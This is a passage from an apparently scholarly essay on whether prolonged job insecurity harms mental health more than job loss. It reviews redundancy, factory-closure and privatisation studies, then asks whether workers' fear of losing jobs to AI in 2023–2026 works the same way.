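The Australian study seems the better test of whether expecting a job loss makes it worse, and the British study has the cleaner set of redundancies. Both find that mental health falls before people lose their jobs. Fear probably explains part of that fall, but the Australian results make it unlikely to be the whole explanation.

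The studies agree more about what happens afterwards. In Miele's sample, 574 people moved straight to another job and 607 became unemployed. Both groups' wellbeing had fallen by 1.2 to 1.3 points before the redundancy. Afterwards, the unemployed group was 1.7 points below its old level, while the people who had switched jobs were back to theirs, and a year later they were 1.4 points above it. Moving straight to another job spared them the distress of unemployment, but not the distress beforehand. In Australia, people with new jobs were no longer measurably worse off by the second quarter, whereas those still out of work after a year were about 3 points down.

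People who switched jobs in time were more likely to be married and to have a degree, and their industries had more vacancies. Miele adjusted for these differences, but drive or good contacts may still have helped. Those who expected the redundancy were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid unemployment, which matters for how much notice the law should require. The recovery doesn't show what caused the distress, because a new job takes someone away from both the threat and the bad workplace.

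### Staff cuts and reorganisation

Studying people who keep their jobs after staff cuts makes it easier to tell cause from effect, since one worker's depression is unlikely to make a company shrink. In *Workforce reduction, subjective job insecurity, and mental health*, Reichert and Tauchmann (2017) found a strong link between staff cuts and poorer mental health among private-sector employees in Germany who kept their jobs. By Miele's comparison, the effect of surviving staff cuts was about a third as large as the average fall in mental health before a redundancy in Britain.

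They also tried to isolate the effect of insecurity by using staff cuts as an instrument. An instrument here is an outside event that affects people's health only by changing how insecure they feel. If staff cuts meet that condition, any difference in health linked to them must come from the insecurity.

Staff cuts probably don't isolate the effect of insecurity, since the extra work and upheaval they bring can also harm people who feel safe in their jobs. *Dealing with Job Insecurity*, by van der Meer, van Huizen and Plantenga, makes this objection to an earlier version of the German study. Using staff cuts as an instrument increased the estimated harm from insecurity, but if reverse causation were the main problem, the estimate should have fallen. The increase suggests that the instrument was picking up other effects of the cuts, although most of the estimates were too imprecise to be statistically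 significant.

A well-known British study has the same weakness. Jane Ferrie and colleagues compared civil servants who knew their agency would be privatised with others who knew theirs would not. The first group's health worsened, especially among men. But privatisation also brought major reorganisation, as Caroli and Godard (2014) note in *Does Job Insecurity Deteriorate Health?*. They also cite a study of French energy utilities, where restructuring harmed the mental health of staff with civil-servant status. Those workers presumably had little reason to fear dismissal, so the reorganisation alone may have caused the harm. Studies of AI exposure will have a similar problem wherever employers bring in AI and reorganise work at the same time.

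In a study that Green reviews, people in Australia, Canada, Switzerland and Britain became more distressed when they moved from a secure job to an insecure one. Unemployed men in Australia also became more distressed if they took a job that felt very insecure, which supports the view that a bad enough job can be worse than none. But these comparisons don't show how much of the harm comes from uncertainty, because insecure jobs are often worse in other ways too, such as giving people less control over their work.

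### Laws and benefit claims as outside causes

Caroli and Godard looked for an instrument for job insecurity that was unrelated to events inside a company. They used 2010 data on 4,749 men with permanent jobs in 22 European countries, who said how far they agreed that they might lose their job in the next six months. Without the instrument, insecurity was associated with nearly every complaint in the survey, including back pain, insomnia, and depression or anxiety. Men whose insecurity was one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to report poor general health. Controlling for working conditions and pressure at work cut this to 1.9 points, so more than a third of the association may come from insecure jobs being worse jobs.

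Their instrument combines two facts. Some countries make dismissal much harder than others, and some industries dismiss far more people than others when the law allows it. Strict laws should therefore reassure workers most in industries that would otherwise dismiss many people. The researchers estimated each industry's natural dismissal rate from the United States, where the law offers almost no protection. As expected, strict laws reduced insecurity most in the high-dismissal industries.

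When the analysis used only this source of insecurity, the effect remained statistically significant for headaches or eyestrain and for skin problems, but not for depression or anxiety, insomnia and most other complaints.

This is weak evidence that insecurity leaves mental health unharmed. Only 8% of the men reported depression or anxiety, in answer to a single yes-or-no question, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect. The instrument also had only a modest influence on how insecure people felt, which makes the estimates erratic. The coefficient for headaches was about ten times the one from the ordinary comparison, which is hard to believe, and overall fatigue seemed to fall as insecurity rose. In addition, strict dismissal laws make a job safer but can make a lost job harder to replace, so the two effects on wellbeing may partly cancel out.

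Van der Meer and colleagues studied a Dutch panel from 2008 to 2013, when unemployment rose from 3.9% to 7.3%. Their instrument was different: the number of people newly claiming unemployment benefit in the month when employees rated their chance of losing their job. They found no causal effect on mental health. Their ordinary fixed-effects estimate was also small. Going from no chance of losing the job to certainty lowered mental health by 1.6 points out of 100, compared with the 3.9 points Green found for Australian men.

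The Dutch estimate may be too low. Participants reported their job security in the summer and their mental health in November and December, and the sample included only people who still had a job in December, which left out many of the workers whose fears had come true. But the people in the sample had kept working while unsure of their jobs, and they matter most to the argument about prolonged insecurity. The harm appeared only at high levels of perceived risk, and mainly among men, especially those without a partner.

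An estimate this small would change the totals for the whole population. In 2013 the average Dutch employee put the risk of losing their job at about 22%. If being certain of losing it means a loss of 1.6 points, the average loss across the labour force is roughly 0.3 points. Unemployment of 7.3%, at the German estimate of 4.6 points per unemployed person, also gives an average loss of about 0.3. Combining figures from two countries is crude, but it shows that the German finding that insecurity does more total harm than unemployment depends on an estimate of insecurity's harm that the Dutch data don't support.

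### What data would settle it

Yearly interviews are too far apart to show when the harm began, and household panels collect too little information about people's workplaces. Bargain and colleagues had no data on employers and tried to use job satisfaction instead, but the results were inconclusive. Medical records alone won't solve these problems. Miele cites research on workers who kept their jobs through staff cuts, in which use of psychotherapy rose only after 6 months and diagnoses of mental illness only after 18. With delays that long, harm done while people were waiting can look like harm from the job loss.

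A better study would interview the staff of many companies every month, starting before anyone had reason to worry. Interviewers would ask about mental health, workload, hours, relations with managers, and how likely people thought they were to lose their job and to find another. Researchers would link the answers to employers' records of who was at risk and when each person found out. The German Job Search Panel interviews people monthly, but they join only after registering as jobseekers, so it can't show how they felt before the threat.

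The most useful cases would be reorganisations in which some jobs are at risk and others are guaranteed. Where employers dismiss their newest staff first, for example, long-serving workers go through the same upheaval with much less risk of losing their jobs. If uncertainty does the harm, the newer staff's mental health should fall further, whereas a deteriorating workplace should affect both groups equally. The clearest evidence would come if the employer then told some of the threatened workers that their jobs were safe. If their mental health recovered while their workload stayed as heavy, uncertainty must have caused much of the harm.

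## Does knowing the worst bring relief?

When workers learn that their jobs are safe, the uncertainty and the threat of job loss end together, so a recovery in wellbeing can't show which of the two was causing the harm. A clearer test is what happens when workers learn that they have lost their jobs, because that ends only the uncertainty. If uncertainty is what hurts, they should feel better, at least for a while. Burchell believes they do, and counts it as further evidence that insecurity can hurt more than unemployment. Several well-known studies seem to support him, but most of their results are weaker than later summaries suggest.

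### Two factory closures

Cobb and Kasl (1977), in *Termination*, followed 100 men who lost their jobs when two Michigan factories closed in the 1960s, a paint factory in a large city and a shop display fixture factory in a small town. The men were married, mostly in their forties and fifties, and had worked there for 17 years on average. Nurses visited them at home about six weeks before the closure, about six weeks after it, and again after roughly 6, 12 and 24 months. They also visited 74 men who worked at four companies that were not closing.

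At each stage the men kept a diary for two weeks, marking the days when they felt less well than usual, and answered questions about their mood. The table gives their scores in standard deviations above or below the comparison group. Higher scores are worse.

| Visit | Days feeling unwell | Depression | Anxiety and tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks before closure | +0.44 | +0.35 | +0.12 |
| 6 weeks after | −0.44 | +0.30 | +0.01 |
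| 6 months after | +0.36 | +0.21 | −0.16 |
| 12 months after | −0.22 | +0.33 | −0.09 |
| 24 months after | −0.55 | +0.22 | −0.07 |

The factory closure had no overall effect on depression or anxiety, which are closer to what Burchell measured. The first column suggests some relief, as the men had far fewer bad days once the factory had closed, about three fewer per fortnight, but this improvement had gone by six months.

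The zigzag in the first column may also be partly due to seasonal adjustment. Men in the comparison group reported 4.1 bad days a fortnight from December to February and 1.7 from March to September, so Cobb and Kasl adjusted for the season. Both factories closed between September and the end of the year, so the second visits fell mostly in late autumn and winter, when the adjustment lowers the scores, and the six-month visits mostly in spring and summer, when it raises them. An adjustment that was too strong would produce the same fall and rebound. However, Cobb and Kasl found a similar seasonal pattern in national health surveys and company sickness records, so the adjustment is unlikely to explain the whole swing.

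The average mood scores combine two groups whose mood changed differently. By the second visit, about half the men had found new jobs. Their depression had fallen by 0.43 standard deviations and their anxiety by 0.45, both statistically significant. Among the men still out of work, depression had risen by 0.30 and anxiety by 0.18, although neither rise was clearly beyond chance.

The study also can't show what happens when bad news arrives, because the men had heard it well over a year before the first visit. The paint factory's workers learned in November 1963 that it would close, and the job losses began in September 1965. At the first visit they didn't know whether they would find other work, and those who had found it by the second visit were the ones who felt better.

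*Termination*'s best evidence for Burchell comes from a third factory, which gets much less attention. Its owners planned to move production to a neighbouring state but took so long that the 28 men in the study kept their jobs for two years under constant threat. Cobb and Kasl measured the gap between what the men wanted from work and what they had. Six months after the other two factories closed, the gap was back to about normal for the men who had worked there, but 1.28 standard deviations above normal for the threatened men. Feelings of insecurity about the future also faded among the men who had lost their jobs and grew among those still waiting.

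The researchers thought this group too small for a proper comparison, since only 28 of the 74 men selected gave enough information. The factory also kept moving the men between jobs, which seems to have done the most harm to their sense of using their skills. The same problem arose with downsizing, where reorganisation and fear occur together.

Blood pressure readings give some evidence that the threat of job loss itself does harm. Twelve men had high readings before the closures, and nearly all were back in the normal range by the end of the study. People selected for one high reading tend to have a lower one later anyway, but in the comparison group new cases and recoveries balanced. Cobb and Kasl think the threat raised the men's blood pressure and settling into a new job lowered it. Of the eight men with the poorest job prospects, five developed high blood pressure, compared with one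 expected by chance.

### Swedish women before and after job loss

Burchell's main evidence for relief is Brenner and Levi (1987), *Long-term unemployment among women in Sweden*. The researchers measured women's GHQ scores and cortisol seven times, from one month before they became unemployed to two years after. By Burchell's account, the women's GHQ scores were at their worst and their cortisol at its second worst just before the job loss, and both improved markedly but briefly when they lost their jobs. The GHQ asks people to compare themselves with their "usual" state, which might explain the improvement in their scores but can't explain the improvement in cortisol.

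The cortisol figures also count against him, though. Cortisol rose over the first year without work, and if the level before the job loss was only the second highest, the women must have been under more physical stress at some point during unemployment than while they were waiting.

In their abstract, Brenner and Levi instead emphasise a strong stress reaction around the time of the job loss, followed by gradual recovery on the physical measures. Many of the unemployed women still had lower wellbeing and more severe depression than women in work. Some of the unemployed women also took part in a programme meant to soften the effects of unemployment, which may have helped the recovery.

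A larger Swedish study doesn't show much relief either. In *Neuroendocrine and Immunologic Effects of Unemployment and Job Insecurity*, Arnetz, Brenner and colleagues (1991) followed 354 blue-collar men and women, some of whom lost their jobs. They found marked effects on mental wellbeing and cortisol both while people expected to lose their jobs and early in unemployment.

### A transport organisation in Australia

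Dekker and Schaufeli (1995), in *The effects of job insecurity on psychological health and withdrawal*, compared 32 redundant employees of a large Australian public transport organisation with 63 others. Schaufeli describes the design in *Job Insecurity Research is Still Alive and Kicking Twenty Years Later*. Four departments were under threat. Between the first survey and a second two months later, the organisation closed two of them and left the other two waiting. Neither the staff nor the researchers had known which would close, which makes this the closest thing to a proper test. Those whose departments had closed were better off psychologically than those still waiting, and the researchers concluded that the certainty of job loss does less damage than continued insecurity.

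This is evidence that waiting hurts, but the union had negotiated unusually good terms. The redundant staff either moved to other public-service jobs or left with redundancy payments, and nobody lost income. Those who moved may have felt relieved because their jobs were safe again. Those who left were spared the loss of income, one of the main worries of unemployment. Two months is also too short to show whether the relief lasted, and in Michigan the improvement in unwell days had disappeared by six months.

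Schaufeli slightly overstates the design by calling the study "double blind". Nobody knew at the first survey who would lose their job, but everybody did at the second, and people who had just escaped a long threat may have rated their mood higher for that reason.

### The sale of a British government department

In 1986 the staff of the Property Services Agency, which managed British government buildings, had secure jobs. By 1989 they expected the government to sell the agency. *Health effects of anticipation of job change and non-employment* (Ferrie, Shipley and colleagues, 1995) compared 526 of them with 7,607 civil servants from 19 other departments, using answers from before and during the wait for the sale. Men at the agency came to rate their general health lower than men elsewhere did, and reported more recent symptoms and more health problems over the past year. Among women, only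 the rise in recent symptoms was statistically significant. Psychological distress rose more at the agency than elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Ferrie and colleagues suggest that unemployment may be more likely to cause distress than waiting for it.

The Independent's *Job insecurity can cause physical and mental illness* makes a stronger claim. It reports on interviews with 100 of the agency's staff, in which Ferrie traced a "marked decline" in health to uncertainty and lack of control. The staff were hearing conflicting messages from managers, unions and the media. They also described new working practices and worsening relations with managers and colleagues, so the interviews don't separate the effects of uncertainty from those of a bad workplace any better than the surveys do.

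The government completed the sale in December 1992, which settled the agency's future but not that of its staff. By 1994, 43% of the people in the study were no longer in paid work, and 52% of those who were working thought their job was insecure. *Employment status and health after privatisation in white collar civil servants* (Ferrie, Martikainen and colleagues, 2001) compared their health 18 months after the sale. Unemployed people and those in insecure new jobs had more psychological distress than people in secure new jobs, and by similar amounts. People who had left paid work for good had about the same mental health as those in secure jobs, but more long-standing illness, which may be why some of them had stopped working. This fits the idea that a settled outcome is less distressing than an uncertain one, even when it means having no job. But many of those who left for good were near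 retirement age and may have been glad to go.

Ferrie, Shipley and colleagues asked 2,429 men and 931 women in the wider civil service study how secure they felt in their jobs, first in 1995–96 and again in 1997–99. *Effects of chronic job insecurity and change in job security* reports that people who had gone from feeling insecure to feeling secure by the second survey still had higher GHQ and depression scores than people who had felt secure both times. The gap was clear among men and about the same size among women, where it fell just short of statistical significance. People who felt insecure at the second survey fared worse still.

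The researchers adjusted for health at the start of the study, about a decade before the first of these surveys, so anything that went wrong in between could count as an after-effect of insecurity. Mikucka and colleagues also found a small lasting effect in Germany. But both studies mostly describe people whose jobs had become safe, so they can't show the effect of bad news.

### Closer timing

Newer studies examine the time around a job loss more closely, and most show no relief. People who became unemployed in Miele's British study, and Australians who were still out of work after a year, had worse mental health than just before their jobs ended. In the monthly German Job Search Panel, people's mood did not improve when their jobs ended.

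The exception is hair cortisol in the German panel, which fell after the wait even among people who became unemployed. This drop could reflect relief, if the first reading really was above normal.

Monthly interviews might still miss the relief, because many people learn weeks before their last day at work that they will lose their job. Any improvement would start when the employer's letter arrives, so the last month in work might already include it.

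### Electric shocks, colostomies and genetic tests

People who think uncertainty is the main source of harm often cite research from outside the workplace. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker et al., 2016), 45 volunteers guessed whether there was a snake under each of a series of rocks on a screen. Each snake meant a painful electric shock to the hand. The researchers kept changing the odds, and measured stress by self-report, sweating and pupil size. Stress was highest when a shock was 50% likely, and lower when it was almost certain.

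A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 when an event has a 50% chance of happening, 0 when the outcome is certain, and about 0.47 at both 10% and 90%. If stress about job loss followed this measure, a worker who thought dismissal 90% likely would be no more stressed than one who thought it 10% likely. A 10% risk, the most common estimate among Australian employees who saw any risk, would also produce nearly half the maximum stress. In the Dutch panel studied by van der Meer and colleagues, harm appeared only when people thought the risk was high, which looks more like ordinary fear of a bad outcome. An electric shock is also over in a moment, whereas a dismissal may be the start of months without work.

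Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, studied patients who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, operations that divert the bowel to a bag worn outside the body. Some of the operations were permanent, while others might later be reversed. Over the six months after they left hospital, patients with permanent operations became more satisfied with their lives, but those with potentially reversible ones did not. The researchers argue that hoping for a reversal kept people from adapting.

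This result may apply more to unemployment than to insecurity, although it is usually quoted as evidence that certainty helps. An unemployed person who hopes to work again is like the patient waiting for a reversal, so we would expect them to adapt badly. That fits the German men whose life satisfaction barely recovered while they were out of work. Retirement is the closest equivalent to a permanent colostomy, and unemployed people do tend to become happier when they retire. But hopelessness alone doesn't seem to help. Unemployed Germans who thought a new job almost impossible to find were less satisfied than those who thought it only difficult.

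Huntington's disease is an inherited, fatal brain disease that usually begins in middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins et al., 1992) followed 135 at-risk Canadians for a year. Tests raised the estimated risk for 37 and lowered it for 58. The other 40 had either chosen not to take the test or had a result that didn't change their risk. After a year, both groups with a clear result were less depressed and had higher wellbeing than the 40 whose risk was unchanged.

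Even here, bad news did not bring quick relief. The people with a raised risk showed no significant change from their starting level at any single follow-up, only a small decline in distress and depression over the year. They had also chosen to be tested, and people who expect to cope badly with the result may avoid testing. Still, people who had learned that they would probably develop a fatal disease were doing better than people who still had an even chance of escaping it, which is hard to explain if only the outcome matters.

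### What a dismissal leaves open

A test result settles the question that had been worrying people, but a dismissal replaces one uncertainty with others, such as how long the savings will last and whether anyone will hire a 55-year-old. In Michigan, the men's sense of insecurity about the future was about half a standard deviation above normal before the factories closed and still about 0.3 above it six weeks later. Among men with little support from family and friends who went on to spend longer out of work, it rose from 1.16 to 1.46, even though they now knew their old jobs were gone.

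Short-lived relief would also do little to change the comparison between insecurity and job loss. The hypothetical losses used at the start were 0.9 points of life satisfaction a year for unemployment and 0.3 for insecurity. If relief wiped out the whole loss for the first two months, a year without work would still lower life satisfaction by 0.75 points, two and a half times as much as a year of insecurity.

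Studying workers who learn that they will lose their jobs, and who have no new job lined up or guaranteed income, could settle whether knowing the worst brings relief. If their distress did not fall in the weeks after the news, compared with that of colleagues still waiting to hear, that would be strong evidence against the view that uncertainty causes most of the harm. Researchers would need to measure from the day people hear the news, which may be months before the job ends. If distress fell only among those who already had another job, as depression and anxiety did in Michigan, re-employment prospects would be the better explanation.

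## Is worry about AI the same kind of insecurity?

The workers in the studies so far mostly feared a closure, a merger, a sale or a recession. The findings also apply to AI if fear of it works the same way. That depends partly on how many people fear AI, how many it has already put out of work, and whether the fear does the same damage.

### How many workers worry

Gallup asks American workers whether they are worried about various things happening to them "in the near future", including "that your job will become obsolete because of technology". In August 2023, 22% were worried about this and 20% were worried about a layoff (Gallup, 2023). By September 2026, the share worried about technology was 27%, up seven points from a year earlier, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). All the growth in worry since 2023 therefore came in the last year.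 The 2023 poll questioned only 491 workers. If the later polls were about as large, changes of two or three points mean little, but a seven-point rise would rarely happen by chance.

The table adds figures from other surveys with different questions. They come from a 2025 Pew Research Center report on workers, Pew's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*, and Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, which uses Gallup's workforce panel.

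| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that technology will make their own job obsolete | US workers, 2026 | 27% |
| Own job somewhat or very likely to go within five years because of new technology, automation or AI | US workers, early 2026 | about 19% |
| Own job very likely to go within five years for the same reasons | US workers, most surveys 2023–26 | 3–4% |
| AI at work will mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run | US workers, 2025 report | 32% |
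| AI will mean fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years | US adults, June 2026 | 71% |

The 19% comes closest to job insecurity as earlier researchers defined it, because it concerns workers' own risk of losing their jobs. But Gallup's panel question covers five years, while most earlier surveys asked about the next six or twelve months. The 71% is a forecast about the country, and someone can expect AI to destroy other people's jobs without worrying about their own. Opinion has shifted most among young adults. The share of Americans under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

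### Jobs lost so far

US official statistics count layoffs but don't record whether AI caused them. Scripps News reported in *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%. Neither figure is evidence for or against an effect of AI.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, down 41% on the year before (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, and for 214,218 since the firm began counting AI separately in 2023, according to Challenger figures reported in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

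Announcements cover only a small part of the labour market. American employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026, according to official figures quoted by James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. If that month was typical, the cuts blamed on AI come to about 0.7% of all layoffs and discharges over the eleven months. The count also varies widely from month to month, and November's figure of 20,992 was more than 16 times October's. An announcement is also only a plan, which may take years to carry out.

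Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since automation sounds better to investors than falling sales. Labour-market data don't support the employers' explanation, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Counts of announced cuts could also understate AI's effect, because a company that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave never announces a cut.

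Workers' own accounts are no more consistent. James and Pendell asked people who were out of work after a layoff for the main reason, and 1% named AI or automation. Many gave reasons such as restructuring or cost-cutting, which could include decisions that AI influenced. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed adults in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, who commissioned the survey, points out in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) that workers can't easily know whether AI was to blame, and that nobody in the sample was jobless. So the survey missed everyone who lost a job to AI and hasn't found another, the group that matters most for this comparison.

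Three per cent of roughly 160 million employed Americans is nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times the number of job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. The true figure probably lies between the two, but that range is too wide to be much use. Gallup's 27% is roughly 43 million workers, so even with the larger figure for losses, there are about nine worried workers for each one who reports a loss. That is close to the eight to one in the German panel, though the German ratio compares worried and unemployed people at the same interviews, while the American one counts three years of losses.

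Economists often use AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. In the most widely used scores, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, a task counts as exposed if a language-model tool would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Dominski and Lee that linked a more up-to-date measure to US employment data. Between late 2022 and early 2025, employment fell by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points more for each extra 10 points of exposure, and unemployment rose in the most exposed occupations. That is a big effect, but an occupation can also shrink because employers stop recruiting or workers move to other kinds of job, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people AI has put out of work. Dixon cites other researchers, in the US and elsewhere, who found no widespread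 effect.

### Exposure, use and fear

Exposure to AI is easy to confuse with using it or fearing it. A payroll clerk may work in a highly exposed occupation but never use AI or think about it. A software engineer may use it all day and either enjoy his work more or expect to lose his job soon. As Yu (2026) notes in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, the two most common exposure measures do not record whether anyone has deployed AI or lost a job.

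Four recent studies link AI to workers' wellbeing. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) covers Finland, *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026) covers Japan, and *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) covers Germany. The fourth is Makridis's analysis of the Gallup panel. Earlier, Abeliansky and colleagues studied industrial robots, and Blasco and colleagues studied French workers in jobs that machines could do.

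| Study | Follows the same people? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson and colleagues, Finland | Only to see who later changed or lost jobs | Use and fear |
| Yamada and colleagues, Japan | No | Fear, with exposure as an instrument |
| Makridis, United States | Yes | Fear, use and exposure |
| Giuntella and colleagues, Germany | Yes | Exposure |
| Abeliansky and colleagues, robots | Yes | Exposure |
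| Blasco and colleagues, France | No | Exposure |

None of these studies compares people who fear AI with people who have lost a job to it, so they can show whether fear of AI resembles ordinary job insecurity, but not whether it is worse than losing a job to AI.

### What the fear does

Makridis's study is the closest match to the older research because Gallup surveyed the same American workers repeatedly between 2023 and early 2026. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear within five years, their engagement at work was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they had no such concern. Their job satisfaction was 0.19 standard deviations lower, their burnout was 0.18 higher, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. Makridis considers these effects comparable to those in the wider research on job insecurity.

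That suggests fear of AI works much like other kinds of job insecurity. But all four outcomes concern work, and people can be unhappy with their jobs while staying reasonably satisfied with their lives. Workers also rated their fears and their mood in the same survey, a weakness shared by Miele's British study of redundancies.

In the Finnish study's 2023 national survey of 5,742 employees, those who thought technology might soon replace their work were less satisfied with their jobs than others, whether or not their workplace used AI. The fear seems to matter more than the presence of the technology. However, this part of the study compares different people at one moment, so the lower satisfaction could reflect a generally gloomy outlook rather than fear of being replaced.

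Yamada and colleagues surveyed Japanese workers online between December 2025 and February 2026 and analysed responses from the 9,117 who had used AI. Each rated from 1 to 7 how anxious they were that AI might replace their job. More anxious workers were less engaged, found their work less meaningful and were keener to quit. Anxiety had no significant effect on psychological distress, measured on a standard six-question scale, in the whole sample, but it did among younger and self-employed people.

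To rule out temperament as an explanation, the researchers used an International Labour Organization index as their instrument. It rates how far generative AI could automate each occupation, from 0 to 1. A cheerful clerk and a morose one get the same score, so any anxiety predicted by the score shouldn't reflect personality.

The method assumes that people in higher-scoring occupations are more anxious about AI, which the data clearly support. It also assumes that the score affects wellbeing only through that anxiety. The researchers defend this second assumption by saying that the index reflects what the technology can do rather than how any worker feels, that it measures potential rather than actual deployment, and that they adjusted for education and type of employment.

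The defence is weak because high-scoring occupations differ from low-scoring ones in many other ways. Clerical jobs may be duller than nursing and give less sense of purpose, and this would have been true before ChatGPT. The usual safeguard is to compare people within the same broad occupation, but Yamada and colleagues say their data did not allow this. A second index, of automation risk in Japanese jobs, has the same problem. Caroli and Godard's European instrument was less vulnerable to it because they could compare the same industries under different dismissal laws.

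Another reason for caution is that using the instrument made the harm look larger, as in the German study of staff cuts, when correcting for gloomy temperaments should have made it look smaller. This could happen if the index is picking up other drawbacks of exposed jobs. The researchers suggest instead that highly engaged people worry more about AI because they have more to lose, which is possible but hard to check.

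Fear of AI has so far predicted what happens to workers less well than the fear of dismissal that Rätzel and Knabe studied in Germany. Bryson and colleagues used official records to follow Finns who had said in 2018 whether they feared being replaced by technology. Over the next five years, those who did were no more likely to change occupation or return to education, and they were more likely to leave work in only one year, 2020, when the pandemic began. Only about 300 people in the 2018 survey reported the fear, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, and they were worried about the technology of 2018. If such fears seldom come true, more people live with the worry for each one who loses a job.

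The share of Finns who feared replacement barely changed, from 7.9% in 2018 to 7.8% in 2023. Bryson and colleagues suggest that trust and a strong safety net may keep Finns calm. Timing is a simpler explanation, because worry in Gallup's American polls did not rise between 2023 and 2025 either. The Finnish survey also switched from face-to-face interviews to an online form, which may have changed how freely people admitted fear.

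### What using AI does

Using AI doesn't seem to ease people's worry about their jobs. Americans who use it at least several times a week are more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their job will disappear within five years, according to Makridis. In Finland, 15.5% of people who worked with AI feared being replaced, compared with 5.4% of those whose workplace had no AI.

Yet frequent AI users may be safer. James and Pendell found that 62% of laid-off Americans still out of work had used AI once a year or less in their jobs, compared with 50% of people in work. The difference remained after they controlled for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. Employers may prefer to keep the kind of worker who uses AI, so it doesn't follow that learning to use it protects anyone. Still, the most worried workers may not be those in most danger.

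The fear also depends on the employer. Among Americans who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing, the link between frequent AI use and fear was 11 percentage points smaller, even when Makridis followed the same workers over time. Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it was also hard to separate fear from bad workplaces in the earlier studies.

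Finns who worked with AI were more satisfied with their jobs than other employees, but the difference mostly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for occupation, education, health and similar factors. Their engagement was still 12% of a standard deviation higher, and 36% of a standard deviation higher among those who called AI an essential part of their work. Only 99 people were in that group, and 71% of employees said their workplace used no AI, so the results describe an early stage of AI adoption. People who used AI and saw no threat from it had the highest wellbeing.

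Giuntella and colleagues used the German panel to follow workers in more and less exposed occupations from 2000 to 2020. They found little sign that exposure had harmed mental health or life satisfaction, and some improvement in physical health, probably because jobs had become less physically demanding. When they measured exposure by workers' own reports, they found small falls in life and job satisfaction, so the results depend on how exposure is measured. The data also end two years before ChatGPT appeared, at a time when many exposed workers had no reason to feel threatened.

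Industrial robots have threatened jobs more visibly than AI has. According to Yamada and colleagues, Abeliansky and colleagues (2024) found that greater exposure to robots damaged workers' mental health, mainly by making them worry about their jobs. If the same holds for AI, its harm to wellbeing should grow as exposed workers come to feel threatened. Blasco and colleagues (2025) found more severe mental disorders among French workers in automatable occupations, and attributed part of this to fear of an unwanted move to another job. Green had noted that there was little evidence about this fear. The fear may matter a great deal with AI, which can take over the skilled parts of a job without eliminating it.

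### A threat to the whole occupation

When a factory closes, its electricians can look for work as electricians elsewhere. If AI can do most of an occupation's work, it can do it for every employer, so a worker's risk of losing the job rises as the chance of finding a similar one falls. This has happened before, as when the copper-cable makers Burchell interviewed lost their market to fibre optics. But those workers could look for jobs that fibre optics didn't affect, while AI may also threaten the other office jobs that a displaced office worker would normally apply for.

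Green's Australian estimates give a rough idea of what this would do. Suppose AI raised a man's yearly risk of losing his job from 10% to 20% and cut his chance of finding one as good from 60% to 30%. His life satisfaction would fall by about 0.09 points, and the poorer prospects alone would lower it more than the higher risk alone. Suppose AI also cut an unemployed man's chance of finding a suitable job within a year from 66% to 33%. The unemployed man's life satisfaction would fall by 0.19 points, and the gap between the two men would widen from 0.31 points to 0.41.

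So a threat to whole occupations supports both the view that prospects matter most and the view that job loss does more harm than insecurity. Many of the encouraging findings about job loss came from Britons and Australians who found work quickly. If AI removes the jobs such people move into, more people will stay out of work or take a lasting pay cut, as the Pennsylvanian men did.

So far, AI disruption has shown up more clearly in people's expectations than in the job market. The share of Americans who are very concerned that people who want work can't find it has risen sharply from 27% in 2022 (Brown and Rothschild, *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, 2026). In a late-2025 survey for the non-profit Jobs for the Future, 39% of workers with less than a year's experience said AI had made it harder to get a job, compared with 25% of experienced workers (Reese, *Worker Anxiety Over AI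 Is Growing*, 2026). But unemployment is low, and Blumenfeld reports that employers' hiring plans for the year are up 36%.

People may also feel less shame about losing a job to a technology that threatens everyone in their line of work, just as Clark, Knabe and Rätzel think unemployment carries less stigma where it is common. This might make an AI layoff less harmful, though people would still lose their pay.

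### A threat without a date

Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Retirements may account for some of the cuts, but thousands of people will wait up to four years to learn whether they will lose their jobs. Few earlier threats lasted so long without a decision. Burchell thought that insecurity wears people down because they have no date from which to start again, so AI seems to strongly support his view that prolonged insecurity does more harm than job loss.

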